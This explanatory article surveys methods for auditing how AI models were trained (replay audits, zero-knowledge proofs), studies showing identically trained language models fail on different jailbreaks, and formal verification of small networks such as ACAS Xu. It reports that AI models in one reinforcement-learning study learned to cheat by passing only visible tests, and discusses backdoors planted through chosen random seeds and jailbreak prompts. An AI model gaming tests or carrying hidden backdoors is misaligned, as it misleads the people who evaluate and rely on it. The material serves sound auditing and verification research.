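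The usual defence against Thompson's attack is to rebuild the compiler with an unrelated one and compare the results. For Open-1B, that would mean a second library, written by someone else to the same rounding rules. This looks feasible, because *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a program called Hawkeye that reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU.

Thompson's trick also resembles the owl experiment, since neither the password nor the preference for owls appeared in anything an auditor could read. A second arithmetic library would not help in the owl experiment, because the calculation there was correct.

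### Checking only some of the steps

Replaying part of a training run to check it predates Open-1B. In proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and a verifier repeats the stretches where the weights changed most. Rounding keeps the results from matching exactly, so the verifier has to accept any result that is close enough. Xia and colleagues cite a 2023 critique of such tolerances, which a dishonest trainer can exploit by shifting the model a little at a time.

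Their own system, ReplayAudit, requires exact matches and is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model cheaply with LoRA. The company has to seal a record of every step before it learns which ones the auditor will check. In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, the researchers planted three violations in a run of 100 steps. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth. The company had reported no change in the weights for that step, but the replay produced one. The audit took 145 seconds, and the training took 363.

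ReplayAudit is more likely to check steps with unusual losses or weight changes. In runs of 200 steps, the most unusual 15% of steps included three of the five with a secretly quadrupled learning rate, but at most one of the five with a skipped update. When the number of checks was set to give a 90% chance of picking a bad step, this method cut audit time by 49% or 67% for the altered learning rates but raised it by 38% for the skipped updates. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which kind of cheating to expect, so plain random sampling may be the safer choice.

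*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the checking to the trainer. A program running alongside the training records a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. Outsiders only need to check the certificate it produces. Training takes at most 19% longer and uses at most 11% more memory. However, the practical version relies on deliberately obscure code to stop the trainer from forging or altering the program, which is a lot to assume when the trainer has full control of the machine it runs on and a reason to cheat.

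### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Anyone who does these replays needs the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing either. The company first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to its weights, then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if it had cheated.

Such proofs are practical only because checking an answer can take less work than finding it. Suppose someone claims that the product of two grids of numbers, A and B, is C. Instead of multiplying the grids, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

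A(Br) = Cr

For grids with 1,000 rows and columns, this test takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. A wrong C will usually fail, and if the test is repeated a few times, a wrong C is very unlikely to pass every time. Zero-knowledge systems use more complex tests that also hide the numbers.

The verifier has little work to do, but the company needs a lot of computation to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one LoRA step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving full training is even harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for a small image network. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take 2.3 years.

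Liang and colleagues avoid this by having the company prove how its finished model scores on a test. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and the company commits to its finished weights. The auditor reveals the test text only after that, so the company can't train on it. Although the method's name includes "Proof of Training", it doesn't show how the company trained the model. It supports a behaviour claim about the chosen text, and strictly speaking the claim is about a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers.

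That rounding matters more for provenance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that existing proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, and so verify a different calculation from the one the chips performed. They propose a system that would check the chips' rounded arithmetic in the largest pretraining runs. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results during the run, while devices on the network cables would record what the machines sent each other. An auditor would then demand proofs for randomly chosen operations.

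They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, compared with an earlier estimate of 500,000 times for zero-knowledge methods. But the new figure leaves out the cost of generating the proofs, and nobody has built the system. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, both of which are common at the frontier.

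| Scheme | What a successful check shows | Cost to the trainer | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | The replayed steps match exactly, on several kinds of hardware | 5 times PyTorch's, or 6.7 with hashes | One full pretraining run, 1.61 billion weights |
| ReplayAudit | The sampled steps match exactly, on matching hardware | 13% to 50% more time at 7 billion weights | Fine-tuning, 1.5 to 14 billion weights |
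| Training Witnesses | The fingerprints link up and the sampled steps match, if the trainer can't forge the checker | Up to 19% more time | 100 million to 2 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA steps | Each proved step followed from the committed data and weights | About 1,000 times the step | 3 to 13 billion weights |
| zkLLMPoT | The committed model gets the stated score on the auditor's text | 41 to 131 seconds per 512 tokens, for the main operations | 1.1 to 13 billion weights |
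| Proposal for frontier pretraining | The sampled operations match the published hashes | 2% to 10%, estimated, without the proofs | Not built |

### Who chooses the random numbers

Replaying a run from its seed doesn't show why the trainer chose that seed. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for some architectures, a trainer who picks the random numbers can plant backdoors that no inspection of the weights can reliably detect. This result does not extend to backdoors planted only through data labels. For those, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that someone with the weights and enough labelled examples can reconstruct the rule behind the backdoor, although noticing that such a rule exists is a separate problem.

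A replay offers some protection, because it shows that the starting weights came from the published seed through a standard generator and that nobody picked them individually. But models trained with the same recipe and different seeds can fail on different prompts, so a trainer could still try many seeds and publish the one that suited them best. Open-1B's seed is 42, a number programmers often choose, so such a search is unlikely. A safer rule would be to fix the code and data first, then take the seed from a public source that the trainer can't predict or influence. ReplayAudit's design already uses such a source, a public randomness beacon, to decide which steps to check.

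## The same recipe trained again: models that fail on different prompts

On ordinary hardware, even a public seed doesn't determine which model a trainer gets, because two runs from the same seed can produce models that behave differently. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much such models differ in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's safety training.

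### 150 models from 25 recipes

Chang and colleagues started with DataDecide, a public collection of language models with 1 billion weights. Its 25 training recipes use text from different sources, filtered and mixed in different ways. Each recipe has three models, each trained from a different seed. Chang and colleagues put each of these 75 base models through the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which gave them 150 models.

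Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Another model, WildGuard, classified each answer as a refusal or not. If 14 of the 20 answers to a prompt were not refusals, the model's failure rate on that prompt was 0.7. The researchers calculated the correlation between the failure rates of every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 means they are unrelated.

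Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would not reach 1. The researchers corrected for this with a formula from 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐ × ρ_b)

Here r is the raw correlation, and ρₐ and ρ_b are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability measures how well its failure rates from half of its answers agree with those from the other half, adjusted to the full 20 answers. In one batch of models, the reliabilities ranged from 0.935 to 0.953. If both models have a reliability of 0.945, a raw correlation of 0.930 becomes 0.984, and one of 0.767 becomes 0.81.

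| What the two models have in common | All 25 recipes | The main recipe |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| The same recipe and seed, in separate runs | Not tested | 0.844 |
| The same recipe, with different seeds | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 | Not reported |

Changing the seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. In all 25 recipes, models from the same pretraining run were the most alike.

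A correlation of 0.811 is still fairly high, and the paper's title makes the models sound more different than they are. Some prompts work on almost every model and others on almost none, so any two models will agree to some extent. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model trained from another seed.

The differences matter more for particular prompts. When a prompt got past one model at least nine times in ten, it also got past the other model from the same pretraining run that often in 75.0% of cases. The figure was 60.9% with a new seed and 58.7% with different data. Many of the prompts came from 91 reusable templates. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs with different seeds.

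An auditor who can only send prompts to a model might also use these failures to check where it came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the other model from the same run by comparing failure rates. They found the right one every time, and 50 random prompts were enough 98% of the time. However, all the models had been through the same kind of safety training, and the method may not work as well after a different kind.

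### Training again from the same seed

Repeating a recipe can produce a different model even when the seed is part of the recipe. Chang and colleagues trained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its own seed, using the same code and the same text in the same order, and the starting weights matched the original's exactly. After safety training, the models from these separate runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for a shared run.

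The study's most important result is that the code, data and seed, which are all a developer would normally publish about a run, did not fix which prompts the model would fail on. Only the hardware, software versions and rounding could differ, and Open-1B shows how to remove such differences. The two new runs used the same hardware and software as each other, but their models still had a correlation of only 0.851.

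In a shorter trial, runs from this seed had slightly different weights after one step. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2% of the weights' overall size. By the end of full training, the distance between the new runs and the original was about 94% of the distance between runs from different seeds.

The researchers repeated only one seed of one recipe, so the figure of 0.844 could easily change. On harmless prompts, the same-seed models were less alike (0.819) than models from different seeds (0.851), so sharing a seed probably does little to make models alike.

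A trainer who had to use a public seed could still train the model ten times on ordinary chips, where the arithmetic can vary between runs, and keep the result they liked best. A public seed prevents this only if the arithmetic is reproducible too. Even a repeatable run may not be typical of its recipe. Someone who trained Open-1B again with seed 43 should expect a model with somewhat different weaknesses.

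### How often a model fails

Correlation ignores the overall level of failure. If one model failed exactly half as often as another on every prompt, their correlation would still be 1. Chang and colleagues therefore analyzed average failure rates separately, and here the recipe mattered much more. It explained about 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. With only 25 recipes, these shares are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

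If several models from one recipe fail often, the next one will therefore probably fail often too. But a single model is a poor guide to its recipe's failure rate. In 23.4% of comparisons, ranking two recipes by one model from each gave the opposite order from ranking them by their six-model averages. One model's failure rate was typically 3.44 percentage points from its recipe's long-run average, and averaging models from three pretraining runs reduced this difference to 1.99 points.

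### Checking the judge

WildGuard made many mistakes, and nearly all of them were answers wrongly labeled as failures to refuse. It gave that label to 52.8% of answers, but a check against human labels suggests the true figure was about 27.8%. This could distort the main comparison, because two models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical answers. If WildGuard mislabels both in the same way, the models will look more alike than they are.

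To test for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing which model had written them or how WildGuard had labelled them. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models from the same run than for models from different seeds. WildGuard's labels for the same answers gave a difference of 0.203. The effect seems real, but its size is uncertain because the 95% interval for the difference from the human labels runs from 0.036 to 0.294. Labellers from outside the project would have been better, especially as one of the two had registered the study's predictions.

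All the models also came from one family and had similar safety training. On the main recipe, replacing the safety data with other public data barely changed the gap between same-run and different-seed models (from 0.175 to 0.178).

### Underspecification

Researchers had seen the same problem in other kinds of model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the process then favours the models that will also do well on other kinds of data.

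The two-weight network for journey times shows this. Suppose that every journey in the data passes one traffic light per kilometre and takes two minutes per kilometre. Any weights that add up to 2 then fit perfectly. Because the number of kilometres always equals the number of lights, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Training from 0.5 and −0.3 ends at 1.4 and 0.6, while training from −0.3 and 0.5 ends at 0.6 and 1.4. Both networks are exactly right on journeys like those in the data. For 10 kilometres of motorway with no lights, one estimates 14 minutes and the other 6.

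D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

Similarly, the accuracy of ten models that looked for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Among ten models that classified skin conditions, some looked less fair across skin types than others, but chance could explain most of that variation.

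The DataDecide models fit the same description. Their average scores across ten standard benchmarks had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points among models from the same recipe, so a developer looking at those scores would have had little reason to expect different weaknesses.

### How a tiny change grows

Underspecification explains why training can produce many acceptable models, but not why rounding can switch between them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied the effect of small changes by removing every other source of randomness. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order with deterministic arithmetic. They then measured the loss at points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises along the way, the copies have settled in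 separate low-loss regions. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to cause this.

*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same effect from an early change of size 10⁻⁷. In both studies, later changes had much less effect. Kwok and colleagues also found that pretrained networks were usually orders of magnitude more stable. That fits the 0.984 in the jailbreak study, where both safety training runs started from the same pretrained weights.

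### Evidence from larger models

Chang and colleagues stopped at 1 billion weights because they needed several complete pretraining runs of one recipe, which quickly become expensive. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting values. Each run took about 15,000 hours of computing on an A100 chip. The models' average scores hardly differed. On HellaSwag, a benchmark with about 10,000 questions, the mean score across the models was 70.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three models with 3 billion weights, each trained from a different seed.

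*Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences on several benchmarks across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-weight model, even when the data order was fixed. Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar in nearly all the runs, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

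The differences may shrink as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that late in training, the predictions of models from different seeds became more similar again in larger models but not in smaller ones. In the jailbreak study, the gap between same-run and different-seed models was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three model sizes are too few to predict the gap in a frontier model.

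Chance can matter after pretraining too, especially when the later training introduces a new behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), changing only the fine-tuning seed moved one small model's harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with two seeds on each of 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights. Two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, with only one. This count somewhat exaggerates the role of chance, because a model could fall just short of statistical significance with one seed and just pass it with the other. The Llama model's measured effect was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other.

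*hacktrace* (2026) reports ten runs of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, all with the same settings but different seeds. In seven runs, the model learned to cheat, writing code that passed the tests visible to the model at least 90% of the time and the full set less than 2% of the time. Two runs collapsed. The model from the last run did not cheat, but it solved almost nothing. A developer who had trained only that model would not have known that this training usually teaches cheating.

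### Certifying a recipe or a file

A test result applies only to one file of weights and exact copies of it. A retrained model therefore needs to be tested again, even if the code, data and seed have not changed, unless its weights match the old ones bit for bit.

An auditor should start with the prompts that made the previous model fail, since many will also make the new one fail. But the new model may have weaknesses that the old one did not, and a developer who tested only those prompts would miss them.

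Someone could also certify a recipe, but they would have to test models from several complete runs and report a range, such as failure on 25% to 31% of a set of prompts. Few developers would pay to pretrain a frontier model three times for this, and the certificate would cover only that exact recipe. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), cited by Chang and colleagues, compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in about the last 1% of the text. The branches refused requests at similar rates after the first stage of later training, then diverged after identical further training.

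When only a single file is certified, a developer can also cherry-pick which one. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict outcomes such as loan repayment. It shows that a developer could reverse the decisions about a large share of individuals by searching through reasonable-looking versions with similar accuracy. An auditor with the code and data would find nothing wrong, because the chosen model does come from them. The paper recommends that developers register their plan before training, including how they will search for a model. Choosing the best of several runs can be sensible, but the auditor needs to know how many runs there were, and should test the chosen model on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

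The same model file can give different results when a company runs it with lower-precision arithmetic. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested a model with 24 billion weights that classified people as employed or not. The version with 8-bit numbers selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the 32-bit version. The gap between the sexes was 4.17 percentage points in the 8-bit version and 5.67 in the 32-bit version, so only the 8-bit version passed a test of equal treatment with a limit of 5 points. Zhang and Chu do not conclude that the 8-bit version is fairer, because both results were close enough to the limit for sampling error to matter. With a smaller model and strict 32-bit arithmetic, three different graphics chips gave the same 204,204 decisions as a more precise 64-bit calculation. A certificate should therefore specify the number format as well as the file,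 and a company that switches to 8-bit numbers to save money should repeat the tests.

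## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: what can be proved about learned weights

An auditor can sometimes prove that a claim about a small network's behaviour holds for every input in a stated range, rather than relying on tests. Such a proof is about the finished weights, so it holds however the developer trained them. The proofs in Certigrad and TorchLean are about training code instead.

Much of this work uses ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified aircraft hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of a prototype of these networks.

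### What the networks compute

Each network takes five numbers:

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians |
| ψ | The intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians |
| v_own | The aircraft's own speed, in feet per second |
| v_int | The intruder's speed, in feet per second |

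Each network returns five scores, one for each possible piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn to the left or right (1.5° per second) and a strong turn to the left or right (3° per second). The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine.

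The collision-avoidance network has about 13,000 weights and 300 ReLUs, arranged in six layers. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), which microgpt also uses, replaces negative numbers with zero.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The third is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In symbols, if

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

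then

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

where each y is a score. A computer can work with this specification because it consists of simple comparisons between numbers. But it is much narrower than "prevents collisions". Two aircraft flying head-on at these speeds approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. In that time, a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3°. A network could satisfy this property and still give every warning too late.

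### Proof by cases and proof by bounds

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how these proofs work. This one is adapted from an example in *Reluplex*. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0)

Suppose an auditor wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU is either active, which means that it passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, which means that it returns zero. That gives four cases:

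| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Possible when | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x ≥ 0 | x, at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x ≤ 0 | −x, at most 1 |
| Active | Active | x = 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0 | 0 |

The output is at most 1 in every case, so the property holds. Within each case the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can check whether the property holds there.

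An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, avoids nearly all of them. It searches for a counterexample while temporarily ignoring some of the ReLUs, then corrects the ones whose values don't fit. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the program to determine the state of all the others.

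Calculating bounds takes less computation. When x is between −1 and 1, each ReLU returns something between 0 and 1, so y must be between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out 1.6, because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, when they can't both return 1 for the same x.

Linear bounds keep track of x. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

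max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For the two ReLUs in the example, this gives max(x, 0) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and max(−x, 0) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting into cases. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes CROWN, a widely used method that carries such bounds through a whole network.

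Bounds like these are sound (they never prove a false property) but incomplete (they sometimes leave a true one undecided). When that happens, a verifier can split the problem and compute new bounds for each part, which is called branch and bound. In the example, plain intervals succeed after one split, at x = 0. Repeated splitting makes the method complete, but it can take exponentially long.

The choice of bounds matters more in deeper networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for part of a CROWN calculation, a lower bound changed by 5.6 in a four-layer digit classifier and by 792 in a six-layer one.

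### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues show that checking such properties is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that could always find a counterexample quickly, or show that none exists, would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of these is 3-SAT, in which someone has to make a list of statements such as "A or B or not C" all true at once. A network can represent the puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not C" is 1 − C, and "A or B or C" is

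1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C))

This gives 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n statements. Its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that could always decide whether the output can reach n would solve every such puzzle.

The inputs also have to be 0 or 1, not something in between. For this, Katz and colleagues add the expression

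max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

where ε is a small number, and require its value to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, that condition excludes nothing, because it holds for every x from 0 to 1 (at x = ½, for example, the value is 0). Requiring the value to equal ε repairs the proof, since only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy that.

NP-completeness describes how hard verification is for the hardest networks, which an auditor may never encounter. The ACAS Xu results show how much easier a particular network can be to verify.

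### From days to seconds

Reluplex needed a lot of time in 2017:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1500 if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| 3: never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
| 6: "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
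| 7: no strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Undecided | Ran out of time |
| 8: "clear of conflict" or weak left, if the vertical separation is large and the last advice was weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 reflected a real fault, because the network disagreed with the original table on that input. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

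Under Property 2, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex refuted this property for 35 of 36 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers then decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the counterexamples revealed a problem with the specification rather than the networks.

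Since 2020, verification tools have competed every year on a common set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 24 regular benchmarks.

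The three best tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. The limit was 116 seconds per question, but PyRAT, one of the three, settled nearly all of them in less than 4 seconds each. Some of the improvement since 2017 comes from hardware, because these tools use graphics chips.

Judging by the order of the questions, 39 of the 47 refutations concern property 2, which the researchers had already stopped worrying about. Six more concern properties 3 and 4 on networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those networks apply when the aircraft are at least a minute from losing their vertical separation, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice. The last two appear to concern properties 7 and 8. Reluplex had failed to settle property 7, but the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, refuted it in 0.37 seconds.

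At this speed, a developer can repeat the proofs after every training run.

### Larger networks and false proofs

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the regular part of the 2026 competition. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Type of network | Weights | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
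| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The tool settled every question about VGG16 but only 62% of those about the vision transformers, even though VGG16 has roughly 2,000 times as many weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The type of layer and the size of the input range also matter.

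Most proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at a picture x if

|xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i

guarantees that the picture x′ gets the same label as x. This only covers pictures very close to one that somebody chose. It also doesn't show that the label is right.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may reduce the networks' accuracy. One benchmark includes a classifier trained this way that labels 85% of its test pictures correctly. For 60% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. Across six such classifiers, α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for 5% of the pictures.

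The verifiers are programs, and some of their answers were wrong. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Some benchmarks are meant to catch such errors. For one of them, the organisers turned 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, using much the same construction as the NP-completeness proof.

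When nobody knows the answer in advance, a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody refuted any of them, so ACT got full marks, but it also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. An auditor should want more evidence before relying on those extra 77 proofs. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

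This would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second with no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. People may not have read all of its code closely, but they would not need to if they could check its proofs.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the network runs on a computer that rounds. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a simple example. The function

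softsign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

never decreases as x increases, and the proof is short. With 32-bit arithmetic, however, softsign(15) is 0.9375, while the softsign of a slightly larger number, about 15.000003, is 0.93749994. The theorem is correct, but the program violates it.

Manino and colleagues report that rounding differences in whole networks are large enough to invalidate many published safety proofs. One remedy is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. They tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11%, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the rest.

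Rounding can also affect the verifier's own calculations. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

The competition used to allow a small tolerance when it checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another claimed to refute it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the range, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used to reject another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results with other software.

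A developer can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stronger property than necessary. For ACAS Xu, if the rounding error is known to be smaller than 0.01, the developer could prove that the "clear of conflict" score is at least 0.01 above the lowest score.

### Why nobody can specify "harmless"

Both size and attention make it hard to prove a chatbot safe. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, but only for the attention stages in its first two layers, which is far from a guarantee about the model's answers. VGG16 is slightly larger than this version of GPT-2, but its ReLUs are easier to bound than attention, which multiplies together numbers that all depend on the input.

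The specification is a separate problem, and more computing power won't solve it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of what a verifier proves:

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

Φ is the network, X is a set of inputs and S is a set of unsafe outputs. A few inequalities define both sets for ACAS Xu, but for a chatbot, someone would have to define them for text.

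X is the easier of the two. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains, trying every text up to a certain length is infeasible, but a set with a compact pattern is more manageable, such as "Is it safe to take ___ with alcohol?" with the blank filled from a list of medicines.

Nobody knows how to write S for "harmful". Whether an answer is harmful depends on what it means, whether it is true and often who is asking. A list of forbidden sentences would miss paraphrases, and a filter could block the listed sentences without any proof about the model.

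If we defined S with a second network that scores harmfulness, a proof that the score never exceeds some limit would inherit that network's mistakes. For example, WildGuard, the judge in the jailbreak study, counted nearly twice as many failures to refuse as there seem to have been.

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, shows how much researchers currently have to simplify. It includes medical questions and sentences in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human. A language model converts each sentence and several rewordings of it into points with 30 coordinates. Verification tools then check whether a tiny classifier, with about 4,000 weights, gives the same label to every point in the smallest box that contains the sentence and its rewordings.

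The two best tools answered all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 refutations. However, the proofs do not cover the language model that produced the points. A box may also leave out a paraphrase that nobody generated. It contains points that match no sentence, so some of the refutations may involve failures that no user could cause.

### A drug-dosing network and its patient

Even a good specification for a network may not describe the outcome people care about. An airline wants to know that aircraft won't collide, which depends on both the network's advice and how the aircraft move afterwards. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) show how to connect a specification to an outcome, using a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection.

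Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs. Sirman and colleagues wanted to prove that the concentration never goes above a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts. Network verifiers can't prove this alone, because they check one decision at a time.

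A standard formula describes the concentration at time t after a dose D:

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

V is the volume through which the drug spreads, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and removes it. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as m × D, where m depends only on the patient. The network then has to satisfy one condition:

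current concentration + m × dose ≤ limit

As an invented example, suppose the limit is 20, m is 0.02 per milligram and the current concentration is 14. The network may give at most 300 milligrams, because 14 + 0.02 × 300 = 20. For a given patient, the condition is linear in the concentration and the dose, so the network verifier Marabou can check it for every permitted input.

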